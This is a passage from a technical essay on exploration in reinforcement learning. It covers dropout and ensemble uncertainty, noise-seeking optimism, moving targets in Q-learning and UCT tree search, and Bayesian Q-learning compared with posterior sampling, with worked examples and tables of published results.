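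They work out the simplest case exactly, a linear network with d units that estimates a single mean. If dropout keeps each unit with probability p, the standard deviation of the predictions is the average prediction multiplied by

√((1 − p)/(dp))

With 128 units and p = 0.75, this spread is about 5% of the average prediction, however many samples the learner has seen. An action with an estimate of exactly zero would have no spread, even after a single try. Moerland and colleagues used the same keep probability for their dropout-only version, with 128 units in each hidden layer, but their network had several nonlinear layers, so the 5% is only an illustration.

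Spread that never shrinks does harm even in a bandit. Osband and colleagues consider Thompson sampling with dropout on two arms that pay 1 with probabilities ½ and slightly more than ½. The dropout mask always has some chance of switching off every unit behind the better arm's estimate, and this chance doesn't fall with experience. Regret therefore grows linearly, although the lower bound they prove is very loose. Dropout also failed on long chains in their own test problems, even after they tuned the dropout rate and how often to draw a new mask.

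It is unclear why the dropout-only version beat ε-greedy on the shorter chains in the 2017 experiments. It did not pass spread back from later states, and by Premise 4 such purely local uncertainty should have been a poor guide there.

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed dropout rate is a defect, so they learn the rate along with the weights, which allows it to fall as data accumulate. They tested this on a straight line with added noise of standard deviation 1. As the data set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the parametric spread fell and the network's estimate of the noise approached the true value of 1. The learned rates dropped from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Dropout can therefore behave roughly as parametric uncertainty should, at least with ordinary labels. However, Osband and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees how fast the spread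 will shrink. The Double Uncertain Value Network kept its rate fixed, and Moerland and colleagues suggested that dropout might be too unstable and too tedious to tune.

### Attraction to noise

Optimism about returns has a different weakness that better estimates don't fix. Osband and colleagues describe a learner that already knows the exact return distributions of two actions. One is a coin toss that returns 1 or 0, and the other always returns 0.9. Thompson sampling over beliefs about the means always chooses the 0.9. A learner that samples from the return distributions instead draws a 1 for the coin half the time, chooses it, and loses 0.4 on average each time. Its expected regret therefore grows by 0.2 per step forever.

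*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed the same problem with an explicit bonus. In simulated ten-armed bandits, the best arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and the other arms' rewards had a standard deviation of 5. A learner that added a fixed multiple of the estimated standard deviation to each arm's average kept choosing the noisy arms. As it learned more, the part of the spread due to parametric uncertainty disappeared, and the bonus reflected only the noise in the rewards.

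Longer tasks have the same problem. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) deliberately trains agents on a grid to maximise their best-case return. It reports that the more risk-seeking agents get higher best-case returns but lower average ones, because their best strategy is to move onto cells with random rewards. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, warn that optimism based on return variance can bias the data a learner collects and hinder convergence. They instead vary the learner's attitude to risk at random, so that the learner is not always drawn to the same noise.

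If anything, noise is a reason to explore an action less. The average of n returns with standard deviation σ has a standard error of σ/√n, so one of Mavrin and colleagues' noisy arms needs 25 times as many pulls as the quiet one to reach the same precision. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that if the means of two distributions are equally uncertain, a new sample from the less noisy one is likely to be more informative. They therefore divide parametric uncertainty by return uncertainty and use the logarithm of the result to choose which past experiences a learner trains on again.

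### Separating the two

Mavrin and colleagues' own answer was to let the bonus fade. They used QR-DQN, a version of deep Q-learning whose network outputs a set of quantiles of the return for each action. Early in training, the spread of these quantiles reflects both the noise and the errors in the estimates. Their method multiplies the spread by

c√(ln t / t)

where t is the number of steps so far, because errors in estimated quantiles shrink at about this rate. It also measures the spread only above the median, since a long lower tail is no reason for optimism. On 49 Atari games, with three runs each, it raised cumulative reward by an average of 483% over QR-DQN with ε-greedy exploration. A few very large gains can dominate an average like this, and the paper singles out a big win in the game Venture. With a constant multiplier, performance in Venture was much worse.

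The shrinking multiplier suppresses noise but doesn't separate it from parametric uncertainty. UCB1's bonus for an arm shrinks as that arm is pulled, whereas this multiplier shrinks as the total number of steps grows. At any given step, a noisy action tried a million times still gets a larger bonus than a quiet one tried twice if the noisy action's quantiles are further apart. With the paper's setting of c = 50, the multiplier is about 1.5 after 10,000 steps and 0.06 after ten million. A learner that first reaches a new part of a game late in training will therefore explore it with little optimism.

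A real separation needs several networks. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train networks that each predict the quantiles of the return, and split the total variance of the predictions into two parts:

- parametric: the variance between networks for the same quantile, averaged over the quantiles
- return: the variance across quantiles, after averaging the networks' predictions

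Suppose two networks each predict two quantiles. For the coin with a million tosses, both predict 0 and 1. They agree, so the parametric part is 0 and the return part is 0.25. For the untried action that always gives a reward of 3, one network might predict 2 and 2 and the other 4 and 4, which makes the parametric part 1 and the return part 0. The Double Uncertain Value Network estimates both kinds of uncertainty, but Clements and colleagues note that it combines them into a single measure. A learner that uses it therefore can't be optimistic about one kind and neutral about the other.

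The networks' predictions can also be similar but wrong. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add the distance between the predictions and the target to the parametric part. This helps only to the extent that the target is accurate, and in reinforcement learning the target contains another estimate.

Three methods from 2026 also base their optimism on parametric uncertainty alone. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives*, each network learns quantiles of the return, but the exploration bonus comes from disagreement between the networks. *Quantile of Means* selects actions by a quantile over an ensemble of estimated averages, so noise in the returns doesn't encourage exploration. The method in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, by Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, learns an expected value and a separate bonus for parametric uncertainty,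 but no return distribution.

These methods avoid the unreliable cook, but they also give up the variation that Moerland and colleagues wanted to exploit. After 1,000 harbour evenings chosen by coin toss, an ensemble would put nearly all the variance in the return part and give the harbour no bonus, just as it would for the cook. In their 2018 paper, Moerland and colleagues left it to future work to separate the spread caused by the learner's policy from the spread caused by the environment, and splitting the variance in two doesn't separate them. Sarsa, which they used in the 2017 experiments, averages over whatever the policy does next, so it would rate the harbour at 5 while the coin-tossing continued. Q-learning needs the distinction less because, once it has tried both restaurants, its target for the bus ride uses the better one, and the harbour's estimated value rises towards 10.

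## Why the targets move in reinforcement learning

In the harbour example, the bus ride was worth 5 while the newcomer chose restaurants by coin toss, and 10 once the newcomer had learned to pick the good one. The city stayed the same, but the newcomer's learning changed the value of the ride. A plain average over all past evenings would still include those when the newcomer chose by coin toss.

Premise 2 starts from this kind of movement, which breaks the proof behind UCB1 because that proof relies on fixed payoffs. Optimism might still work, since a different proof or a slightly different algorithm might handle moving payoffs.

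### Three causes of movement

Moerland and colleagues treat the movement of the target r + γQ(s′,a′) as a single problem, but it has three causes.

The targets move partly because the stored estimate Q(s′,a′) changes. Suppose the newcomer always tosses the coin, starts with an estimate of 0 for both restaurants, and moves an estimate halfway towards the result after each dinner. The good restaurant's estimate goes from 0 to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 over three dinners there. The target for the bus ride changes with it, even though the newcomer's behaviour stays the same.

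The targets can also move because the policy changes, which is why the value of the bus ride rose from 5 to 10. The average target would rise the same way even if both restaurant estimates were exact from the start.

Finally, the mix of visited states can change. This can shift the target when one estimate covers several states, as in a neural network. If the newcomer keeps a single number for "dinner at the harbour", and goes mostly on quiet weekdays at first and mostly on crowded weekends later, that number will shift even if neither kind of evening has changed. In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the mix can't directly move an entry's target, because s and a fix the distribution of s′.

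Learning from full observed returns removes the movement caused by stored estimates, because a full return contains no estimates. A coin-tossing newcomer who records how each whole evening went will see an average near 5 from the start. But returns still depend on the policy. After 100 evenings of coin-tossing and 100 at the good restaurant, the average is about 7.5, which isn't the value of either policy. A change in the mix of states still matters too if the learner lumps states together.

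All of this movement comes from the learner. If its estimates and policy settle down, so do the targets, and the learner can then average over longer and longer stretches of data. Drift in the environment's own rewards and transitions is a different problem, which *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) handles by discarding old data and adding more optimism than usual.

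### How quickly to forget old targets

Suppose the target for some action is 10 for the first 50 updates and 0 for the next 50. With a step size of 1/t at the t-th update, the estimate is the average of all the targets, so it ends at 5. Half of the targets in that average are out of date.

Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, use a larger step size, (H + 1)/(H + t), where H is the number of steps in an episode. Each update multiplies the weight of everything before it by one minus the step size, which is (t − 1)/(t + H). With H = 10, the total weight of the first 50 targets after 100 updates is

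(50 × 51 × … × 60) / (100 × 101 × … × 110) ≈ 0.0008

so the estimate is about 0.008. A step size of 1/√t would also forget the old targets, but it keeps forgetting too fast later on. The table compares the three. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted targets that would produce the same amount of sampling noise.

| Step size | Estimate after 100 updates | Effective number of targets after a million updates |
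|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| (H + 1)/(H + t), H = 10 | 0.008 | about 174,000 |
| 1/√t | 0.02 | about 2,000 |

Jin and colleagues' step size puts most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the learner's targets. For H = 10, the last 100 of 1,000 targets get about 68% of the weight. This window grows with the data, so the noise keeps falling.

Their algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with three additions. It has a separate table for each step of the episode. Every entry starts at H, the highest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1. And each target includes a bonus:

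Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[ r + V(s′) + b ]

Here V(s′) is the highest estimate at the next state, capped at H, and b is proportional to √(H³/t), apart from a logarithmic factor. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

Jin and colleagues show that these estimates are optimistic by working backwards from the end of the episode. Nothing follows the last reward, so the last step is a bandit problem, and the bonus keeps its estimates from falling below the optimal values. At the step before, every target contains a next-state value that was no lower than the optimal value when the learner computed it. The average of these targets can be too low only if the sampled next states were unlucky, and the bonus is large enough to offset that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the episode. With high probability, no estimate is ever below the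 optimal value.

Out-of-date targets therefore keep these estimates optimistic. An old target was computed when the learner overrated the next state even more than it does now, so the target is too high. The estimates can then stay too high for too long, and the learner can keep returning to actions it should have dropped.

The step size limits this. Suppose the learner overrates the next state at its tenth visit to an action. That error enters the estimate at that visit and remains in it at every later one, with a smaller weight each time. With Jin and colleagues' step size, these weights add up to 1 + 1/H. An error can pass through at most H steps on its way back to the start of the episode, so in total it grows by a factor of at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is 2.59 for H = 10 and below 2.72 for any H.

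With plain averaging, the same weights are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, reaching about 4.7 by the thousandth visit. If the error grew by that factor at each of ten steps, it would end up nearly five million times larger. This is the worst case, and real errors may not compound so badly. Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *UCB Momentum Q-learning*, say only that with plain averaging it is unclear how to prove a bound that isn't exponential in H. The larger step size let Jin and colleagues prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of steps.

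Forgetting old targets makes the estimate noisier. As Ménard and colleagues explain, an estimate that relies on about t/H targets needs a bonus wider by a factor of √H. The learner then needs H times as many visits to shrink the bonus to the same size, or ten times as many when H = 10. *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP* (2019) uses the same step size for problems without episodes, where H is roughly the number of steps after which discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy parameter of 0.1, its formula gives an H of about 687. After 1,000 visits to an action, the learner would still be moving its estimate 41% of the way to each new target.

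Ménard and colleagues avoid most of this loss by correcting old targets instead of forgetting them. For each state and action, their learner records the next-state values that its past targets used. When it reaches a next state s′ again, it averages in the new target with a weight of about 1/t and adds a correction of about H/t times the difference between the current value of s′ and the recorded one. The learner never lets its upper bounds rise, so this correction can only lower the estimate, and it fades as the values converge. All the samples still count, but the learner has to store a whole value function for every state and action.

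### Tree search as a bandit with moving payoffs

Tree search is a good test of how targets move when only the policy changes. A game-playing program can build a tree of possible moves from the current position and estimate each move's value by simulating many continuations. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), which treats every position in the tree as a bandit. At each position along a simulated path, the program picks the move with the highest UCB1 index. When the simulation ends, the program includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

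These averages use full simulated returns, so no target contains a stored value that changes, and the rules of the game are fixed. But the payoff from a move near the root depends on which moves the program picks further down, and the program is still learning about those. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), a paper on planning with continuous actions, describes this kind of search as a chain of bandits in which the payoffs at each level drift because the policies below keep changing.

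Early simulations choose the moves below a position with little information, so their payoffs tend to be lower than the position's true value and pull its average down. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in Jin and colleagues' algorithm. Adding UCB1's bonus may not raise the average above the true value, so UCT's index is not a true upper bound, as Coquelin and Munos (2007) point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*.

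They show how badly this can turn out with a chain of D decisions, where the program can either leave and collect a reward or continue. With D = 20, the reward for leaving is 0.95 at the first decision, 0.90 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. The reward for continuing to the end is 1. Until the program has reached the end once, every simulation that continues past the first decision earns at most 0.90, so continuing looks worse than leaving, although its true value is 1. After a million simulations, the index for continuing would be below that true value if the program had tried continuing at least about 2,800 times.

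To continue at some decision, the program needs the difference in bonuses to make up for a gap of at least 1/D between the averages. If it is to reach the next decision m times before it first finds the reward of 1, it must have reached the current one at least e^(m/2D²) times. For D = 20, this means e^(m/800). These requirements pile up from one decision to the next:

- The program explores the exits more than the chain, so visits at least double with each step back towards the root. By the seventh decision, this already requires 8,192 visits.
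- The sixth decision then needs at least 28,000 visits.
- The fifth needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁵.
- The fourth needs a number of visits with more than 800 billion digits, and there are still three decisions before it.

A full binary tree of the same depth has only about a million leaves, so a program could check them all. Coquelin and Munos call UCT "too optimistic" here, meaning that it doesn't explore enough. In the usual sense of the word, UCT is not optimistic enough, because it underestimates the best branch's value.

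Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found that the original proofs had not fully allowed for how rewards between 0 and 1 weaken the effect. Under their corrected bounds, UCT's worst case is still a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D. They also note that the example is deterministic, so a program that remembered which endings it had already seen could avoid the problem. UCT's regret eventually becomes logarithmic because the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing, but this may take far longer than anyone could wait.

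### Changing the bonus

Coquelin and Munos proposed two fixes that make the index a true upper bound with high probability. One multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of decisions still to come, because averages near the root take longest to recover from bad early choices. This makes the program very slow to favor the better move. With 20 decisions, the factor for a move at the root is about 32 million. The bonus would stay larger than the highest possible reward for more than 10¹⁵ visits, and until then the program would try both moves almost equally often, even if one always led to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0.

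Their other fix keeps averages only for the leaves, whose payoffs are fixed. Every other position takes the highest index among the positions directly below it. The targets stop moving because no average depends on the program's changing choices. However, the guarantee weakens as the number of leaves grows, and that number doubles with every extra decision.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, examined what UCT needs in order to converge and found a gap in Kocsis and Szepesvári's published proof. The proof requires the probability that the regret at each position strays far from its mean to be exponentially small. Kocsis and Szepesvári derived this bound from a lemma that assumes a kind of independence that payoffs in a tree don't have. It is also doubtful that the bound holds, because Audibert and colleagues had shown in 2009 that even in a bandit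 with fixed payoffs, the probability of a large deviation in UCB's regret falls only as a power of the deviation's size.

Shah and colleagues therefore built their proof on the weaker property:

1. At the leaves, payoffs are fixed and bounded, so their averages satisfy any power law for deviations.
2. One level up, they require only that each move's average payoff converge to some limit, and that large deviations from it obey a power law. The payoffs may drift on the way.
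3. They show that a UCB rule with a larger bonus then earns an average payoff that converges to the best move's limit and obeys a power law as well, though one with a smaller exponent.
4. That average is the payoff that the next level up sees, so the argument repeats up to the root.

Leaving out constants, their bonus for a move that the program has tried s times, in a position that it has visited t times, is

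t^(1/4) / s^(1/2)

UCB1's bonus, √(2 ln t / s), grows much more slowly with t than the new one. If the program has tried a move 100 times in 10,000 visits, UCB1's bonus is 0.43 and the new one is 1. If the count is still 100 after 100 million visits, UCB1's bonus is 0.61 and the new one is 10. With the new bonus, the program therefore returns much sooner to a move that did badly at first. Shah and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had already used a bonus that grows as a power of t, namely √t / s.

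Their theorem covers trees of fixed depth with deterministic transitions. After n simulations, the expected error at the root is at most a discounted share of the error in the leaf values, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. But the constant in that term depends on the depth and can be enormous. Orseau and Munos study a bonus with the same exponents and a multiplier of 1 on the chain of decisions. This reduces UCT's tower of exponentials to a double exponential, but a chain of 40 decisions still requires at least 2^65,536 simulations. They prove a similar bound for the rule in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, assuming its neural network rates both moves as equally promising. A well-trained network would often do better and steer the search towards the end of the chain.

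Moving targets alone therefore don't defeat optimism, so they can't fully explain why it is rare in deep reinforcement learning. When values are stored in a table, a larger step size and a wider bonus are enough to make an optimistic algorithm efficient. In tree search, a larger bonus is enough for convergence. The known worst cases remain terrible, but people still use optimistic tree search. Coquelin and Munos cite the very promising results of the Go program MoGo, and AlphaGo Zero succeeded with an optimistic rule even though its payoffs moved.

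### What a learner infers from its own targets

The other half of Premise 2 is that the target is computed as if Q(s′,a′) were known. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) works out the consequences for a learner that keeps a posterior.

The Bellman operator, written B, is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation viewed as a procedure. It takes any table or network of action values, Q, and returns new ones:

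B[Q](s,a) = E[ r + γQ(s′,a′) ]

The true values Q^π are the ones that this procedure leaves unchanged. If a learner uses its stored estimates Q instead, its targets average B[Q], which generally equals neither Q nor Q^π. Many Bayesian methods nevertheless treat each target as a noisy measurement of Q^π(s,a). Fellows and colleagues show that these methods actually infer a posterior over Bellman operators.

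In the example of the fifty bus rides, suppose the newcomer's stored guess is that a harbour dinner is worth 7, when it is really worth 4. If the ride itself gives no reward and there is no discounting, every target is 7. A learner that treats these targets as measurements of the ride's value becomes almost certain of a wrong number. Its near-certainty would be justified if it treated them as measurements of B[Q], because the target is 7 when the stored guess is 7.

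Fellows and colleagues prove that if the stored estimates are held fixed, the posterior narrows to the true B[Q], or to the closest function the model can represent, as data accumulate. The learner still has to find estimates that the operator leaves unchanged. Their algorithm does this with two sets of parameters. A fast set fits the targets, while a slow set supplies the stored values used in those targets and gradually follows the fast set.

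Deep Q-learning programs already do something similar for practical reasons. They compute their targets from an older copy of the network, called a target network, and update the copy only occasionally so that the targets stay fixed in between. Fellows and colleagues argue that earlier Bayesian theory can't explain why the second copy is needed, since a single set of parameters would be enough if the targets really were measurements of Q^π.

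They tested this on two control tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging a pole upright. Rewards are sparse in both, and every strong action incurs a penalty, so a learner that explores too little soon learns to do nothing. The learner with both sets of parameters solved each task in all five runs. A version that merged the two sets failed on both tasks. Soft actor-critic, a standard method that explores through random actions, never succeeded, and a variant tailored to these tasks succeeded in one run out of five.

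At first, the merged version explored much like the full one, but its uncertainty estimates never stabilized. This shows that controlling how the targets move can determine whether exploration works. The result is weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because a slowly changing copy also stabilizes training for learners that don't track uncertainty. A later paper, *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023), keeps the idea that a learner without a model of its environment should be uncertain about the Bellman operator, and applies it to the operator for optimal values.

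Corrections for moving targets would not have helped the newcomer on the bus. The fifty targets never moved, so any step size would have given an estimate of 7, and UCB1's bonus would still have shrunk with every ride.

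## Why certainty about a value depends on later choices

After fifty bus rides, the newcomer's estimate of the trip's value still depended mostly on a guess about dinner. Premise 3 implies that the newcomer shouldn't be certain of that value, but Premise 4 implies that standard methods would treat it as certain. We can check both claims with exact numbers in a problem with two decisions and no discounting.

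### A problem with two decisions

A learner starts each episode in state s. Action d pays 1.3 for certain and ends the episode. Action a pays nothing and leads to s′, where the learner has two more actions:

- b, which it knows to be worth 1 on average
- c, which it has never tried, and whose value it believes to follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2

Suppose the learner has taken action a 100 times and then chosen b each time, and the returns from b vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. A local calculation treats these 100 returns as labels for a. Their average is about 1, with a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. Adding two standard errors for optimism raises a's value only to 1.2, so the learner takes d.

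But the optimal value of a is the value of the better action at s′:

Q*(s,a) = max(1, c)

There is a 69% chance that c is worth less than 1, in which case the maximum is 1. Otherwise the maximum is c's value. The table compares this belief with the local one.

| Belief about a | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations | Probability that a beats d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.001 |
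| Propagated | 1.40 | 0.83 | 3.05 | 0.26 |

None of the 100 visits involved c. Another thousand like them would lower the local standard deviation to 0.03 but leave the second row unchanged.

The example assumes that something kept the learner from trying c. If the learner had also added two standard deviations to each value at s′, c would have scored 4 and the learner would have tried it on the first visit. Local optimism can still fail when s′ has many actions. With 100 untried actions there, each trip tests only one but narrows the local belief about a. If none of the actions the learner tried turned out better than b, and the standard error still fell as 1/√n, the learner would stop going to s′ after 45 trips, with 55 actions untried.

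### Which value is uncertain

Under the policy "always choose b", the value of a is 1, and the local calculation correctly assigns it almost no uncertainty. Only Q*(s,a) is uncertain. Moerland and colleagues blur the distinction between these two values. They define the action value for a given policy, which leaves no uncertainty about later choices.

Dearden and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their unknown as the return from taking an action and then following an optimal policy. This quantity is also more useful for exploration. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that its expected value, Q*, determines which action is optimal, so uncertainty about Q* bears directly on which action to choose.

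With a fixed policy, a local calculation of uncertainty is safe only if the learner averages full returns, as in the example. A learner that uses one-step targets still has to pass back its uncertainty about b's value if it has tried b only three times, even though it knows what it will do at s′.

Even for Q*, "policy certainty" isn't quite the right condition. Changing the numbers at s′ separates it from certainty about the value:

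- If c is known to be worth exactly 1, the learner has no reason to prefer either action at s′, but it knows that Q*(s,a) is 1.
- If the belief about c has a mean of 10 instead of 0, the learner is practically sure that c is the right choice, but Q*(s,a) has a standard deviation of 2.
- If b is worth 5, the belief about c is as wide as before, but Q*(s,a) has a standard deviation of only 0.07, because c is very unlikely to be the better action.

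Premise 3 therefore holds for Q* if "policy certainty" means certainty about the value of the best later action. It fails when the later policy is fixed and the learner sees full returns, or when the later options are known to have equal value.

### How Bayesian Q-learning ran into the problem

For each state and action, Dearden and colleagues' learner stores four numbers that describe its beliefs about the mean and variance of the return. If the learner observes a complete return, it can update these numbers with a standard formula. But after one step, it has seen only a reward and the next state, so it must fill in the rest of the return from its beliefs about that state.

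The first method, moment updating, takes a very large number of hypothetical returns from the next state, s′, drawn from the learner's current beliefs. It adds the observed reward to each and counts the whole set as one observation. The learner's confidence in the mean therefore grows as it would after any single observation, however uncertain the value of s′ is. That uncertainty mostly raises the learner's estimate of how noisy the returns are. As a result, the belief about the mean narrows too fast, and the learner settles on a poor strategy too early.

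Mixture updating considers each possible later return x separately. It computes what the learner would believe about a if it had observed x, then averages these beliefs, weighting each by the probability of x. The average is wider than any single belief because different values of x give different means for a. It also no longer fits the four-number form, so the method replaces it with the closest distribution that does. Finding that distribution requires numerical integration.

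The difference is easiest to see if the learner already knows the variance of the returns, σ², and there is no discounting. Let v be the variance of its belief about a's mean return, and u the variance of its belief about the mean return from s′. With k = v/(v + σ²), the updates are:

- moment updating: v ← v − kv
- mixture updating: v ← v + k²(u − v)

Moment updating drives v to zero whatever u is, while mixture updating moves v towards u and stops there. If σ² is 1, and u and v are both 4, then 100 moment updates reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 0.1, while 100 mixture updates leave it at 2. The full method also has to learn σ², so it separates the two kinds of uncertainty less clearly.

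Yet mixture updating wouldn't solve the two-decision problem. Both methods assume that at s′ the learner will take b, the action with the higher current expected value, so the result for a would be the same if c didn't exist. Bayesian Q-learning therefore passes back only its uncertainty about b, but Q* for a depends on whichever action is actually better, which could be c.

Dearden and colleagues' paper describes an earlier method that also passed uncertainty back, Meuleau and Bourgine's IEQL+. It backs up an exploration bonus along with the values, which Dearden and colleagues contrast with bonuses that are "strictly local". Their own contribution was to explain why an obvious Bayesian update becomes overconfident.

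They also proved that moment updating converges to the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, but they only conjectured that mixture updating converges.

### What the 1998 experiments found

Dearden and colleagues tested both updates on three problems:

- In the chain, one action moves the learner forward for no reward until the last state, where it pays 10 each time. The other pays 2 and returns the learner to the start. With probability 0.2, the chosen action has the other's effect.
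- In the loop problem, two loops of five steps share a starting state. One pays 1 per circuit and the other pays 2.
- In the maze, which has 264 states, the learner collects up to three flags on the way to a goal, and sometimes slips sideways.

Dearden and colleagues combined each update with two ways of choosing actions. One was Thompson sampling, with a new draw for every action at every step. The other adds to each action's expected value its value of perfect information (VPI), which is the average gain from learning the action's true value. VPI is positive only if that knowledge could change the choice. In the two-decision problem, c would score 0 + 0.40 at s′ and b would score 1, so a VPI learner would always choose b and never try c. They acknowledge that VPI can leave some actions untried in this way.

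The table gives the average total reward over ten runs. Each phase lasted 1,000 steps in the chain and loop problems and 20,000 in the maze.

| Problem and action rule | Moment, phase 1 | Mixture, phase 1 | Moment, phase 2 | Mixture, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, sampling | 1,481 | 1,210 | 1,894 | 1,307 |
| Chain, VPI | 1,875 | 1,697 | 2,234 | 2,417 |
| Loop, sampling | 190 | 204 | 263 | 237 |
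| Loop, VPI | 317 | 326 | 340 | 340 |
| Maze, sampling | 133 | 128 | 176 | 122 |
| Maze, VPI | 403 | 818 | 660 | 1,100 |

Mixture updating did better in five of the twelve comparisons, worse in six and equally well in one. Its clearest success was in the maze with VPI, where it doubled the reward in the first phase. It did most clearly worse with Thompson sampling, in the chain and in the second phase of the maze. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, mixture updating with VPI had a standard deviation of 650 in the second phase of the chain.

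Dearden and colleagues recommended mixture updating with VPI, which is reasonable for the maze, but in the chain IEQL+ earned more than any Bayesian version, with 2,344 and 2,557 in the two phases. Boltzmann exploration, an undirected method that favours actions with higher estimates, earned 1,024 in the second phase of the maze, not far below the best Bayesian result. Dearden and colleagues tuned every method separately for each problem, so these results probably somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform.

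Mixture updating may have done badly with Thompson sampling because the learner makes new draws at every step. Suppose a learner in the two-decision problem has the correct, propagated belief about a. It goes to s′ in 26% of episodes. There it draws a new value for c, which exceeds 1 only 31% of the time, so it tries c in 8% of episodes. In the other 18% it goes to s′ but then chooses b, which is worse than d. Wider beliefs make such switches more common, and a long chain gives more chances for them.

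### Drawing a whole MDP

Dearden and colleagues treat the learner's beliefs about different action values as independent. They admit that this assumption is "likely to be violated" because the Bellman equation relates the values to each other. This suggests an objection to Premise 4. If separate beliefs about values cause the problem, the learner could hold beliefs about the MDP itself and derive the values from those beliefs.

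*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) describes a learner that draws one complete MDP from its posterior at the start of each trial, computes the optimal policy for it and follows that policy until the next draw. In the two-decision problem, the learner draws a value for c and sets a's value to max(1, c). Over many draws, a's value has a mean of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 0.83, without any special rule for passing uncertainty back. The learner heads for c in 26% of episodes and carries out the plan every time, so it first tries c after about four episodes on average.

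Strens also stores a separate belief for each state and action, but these beliefs are about rewards and transitions. The learner can discover c's reward without learning anything about where a leads, but it does learn something about a's value. Separate beliefs therefore cause a problem only when they are about values.

Strens tested the method on the same three problems, with 256 runs for the chain and loop and 16 for the maze. For comparison, he quoted the 1998 results for VPI with mixture updating. He also ran a learner that planned with its single best estimate of the MDP and explored by sometimes choosing the least-tried action. Each cell gives the rewards in phases 1 and 2.

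| Problem | VPI with mixture updating | Single best estimate | Sampled MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,697 and 2,417 | 2,855 and 3,450 | 3,158 and 3,611 |
| Loop | 326 and 340 | 314 and 376 | 377 and 398 |
| Maze | 818 and 1,100 | 1,508 and 1,800 | 750 and 1,763 |

Sampling whole MDPs beat Bayesian Q-learning except in the first phase of the maze. But the learner with a single best estimate and no posterior also did much better than Bayesian Q-learning in the chain and maze, so much of the improvement seems to come from learning a model of the environment and planning with it. In the maze, Strens also told his learner which states could follow each state.

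Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved a regret bound for this method and named it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL, in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013). Their proof relies on the true MDP and the sampled one having the same distribution, given the data so far. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret equals the average gap between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the real one. The learner collects data wherever that policy takes it, so the gap closes as it learns.

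"(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling" compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that puts separate confidence limits on the rewards and transitions of every state and action. UCRL2 plans as if all of these could be at their most favourable limits at once, so the set of MDPs it treats as plausible can be far too large. The main test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming against the current often fails but leads to a much larger reward. Over 10,000 steps, in episodes of 20 steps, PSRL's total regret was about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2. PSRL also had lower regret on randomly generated MDPs, but those came from the same distribution that it used as its prior.

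The theory has since caught up with these results. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a tighter bound, and Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restrictions on the prior that such bounds had needed. For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, they show that PSRL's average regret grows no faster than

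√(SAH³K)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as K grows. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The result holds even if the learner's prior beliefs about different parts of the MDP are correlated. The extra term isn't always small, though. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is the larger of the two for about the first 20,000 episodes.

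Premise 4 is therefore true of methods that treat each target as a label, but not of Bayesian reinforcement learning in general. Moerland and colleagues restrict their paper to model-free learners, which estimate values without learning how the environment works, and the paper distinguishes uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about values. In PSRL, however, uncertainty about the model determines uncertainty about the values.

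### Planning for what the learner will find out

The right belief about Q*(s,a) isn't enough to decide whether to take a. The learner can expect the mean of 1.40 only if it will know c's value before it chooses at s′. If a learner with only one episode left compared 1.40 with 1.3, it would go to s′, still not know c's value, choose b and get 1.

Bayes-adaptive planning handles this by making the learner's belief, β, part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* gives the Bellman equation for this larger problem, which in the notation used here is

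V(s,β) = max E[ r + γV(s′,β′) ], with the maximum taken over a

where β′ is the belief after the learner has seen what happened. The value of an action now includes the value of what the learner will find out by taking it.

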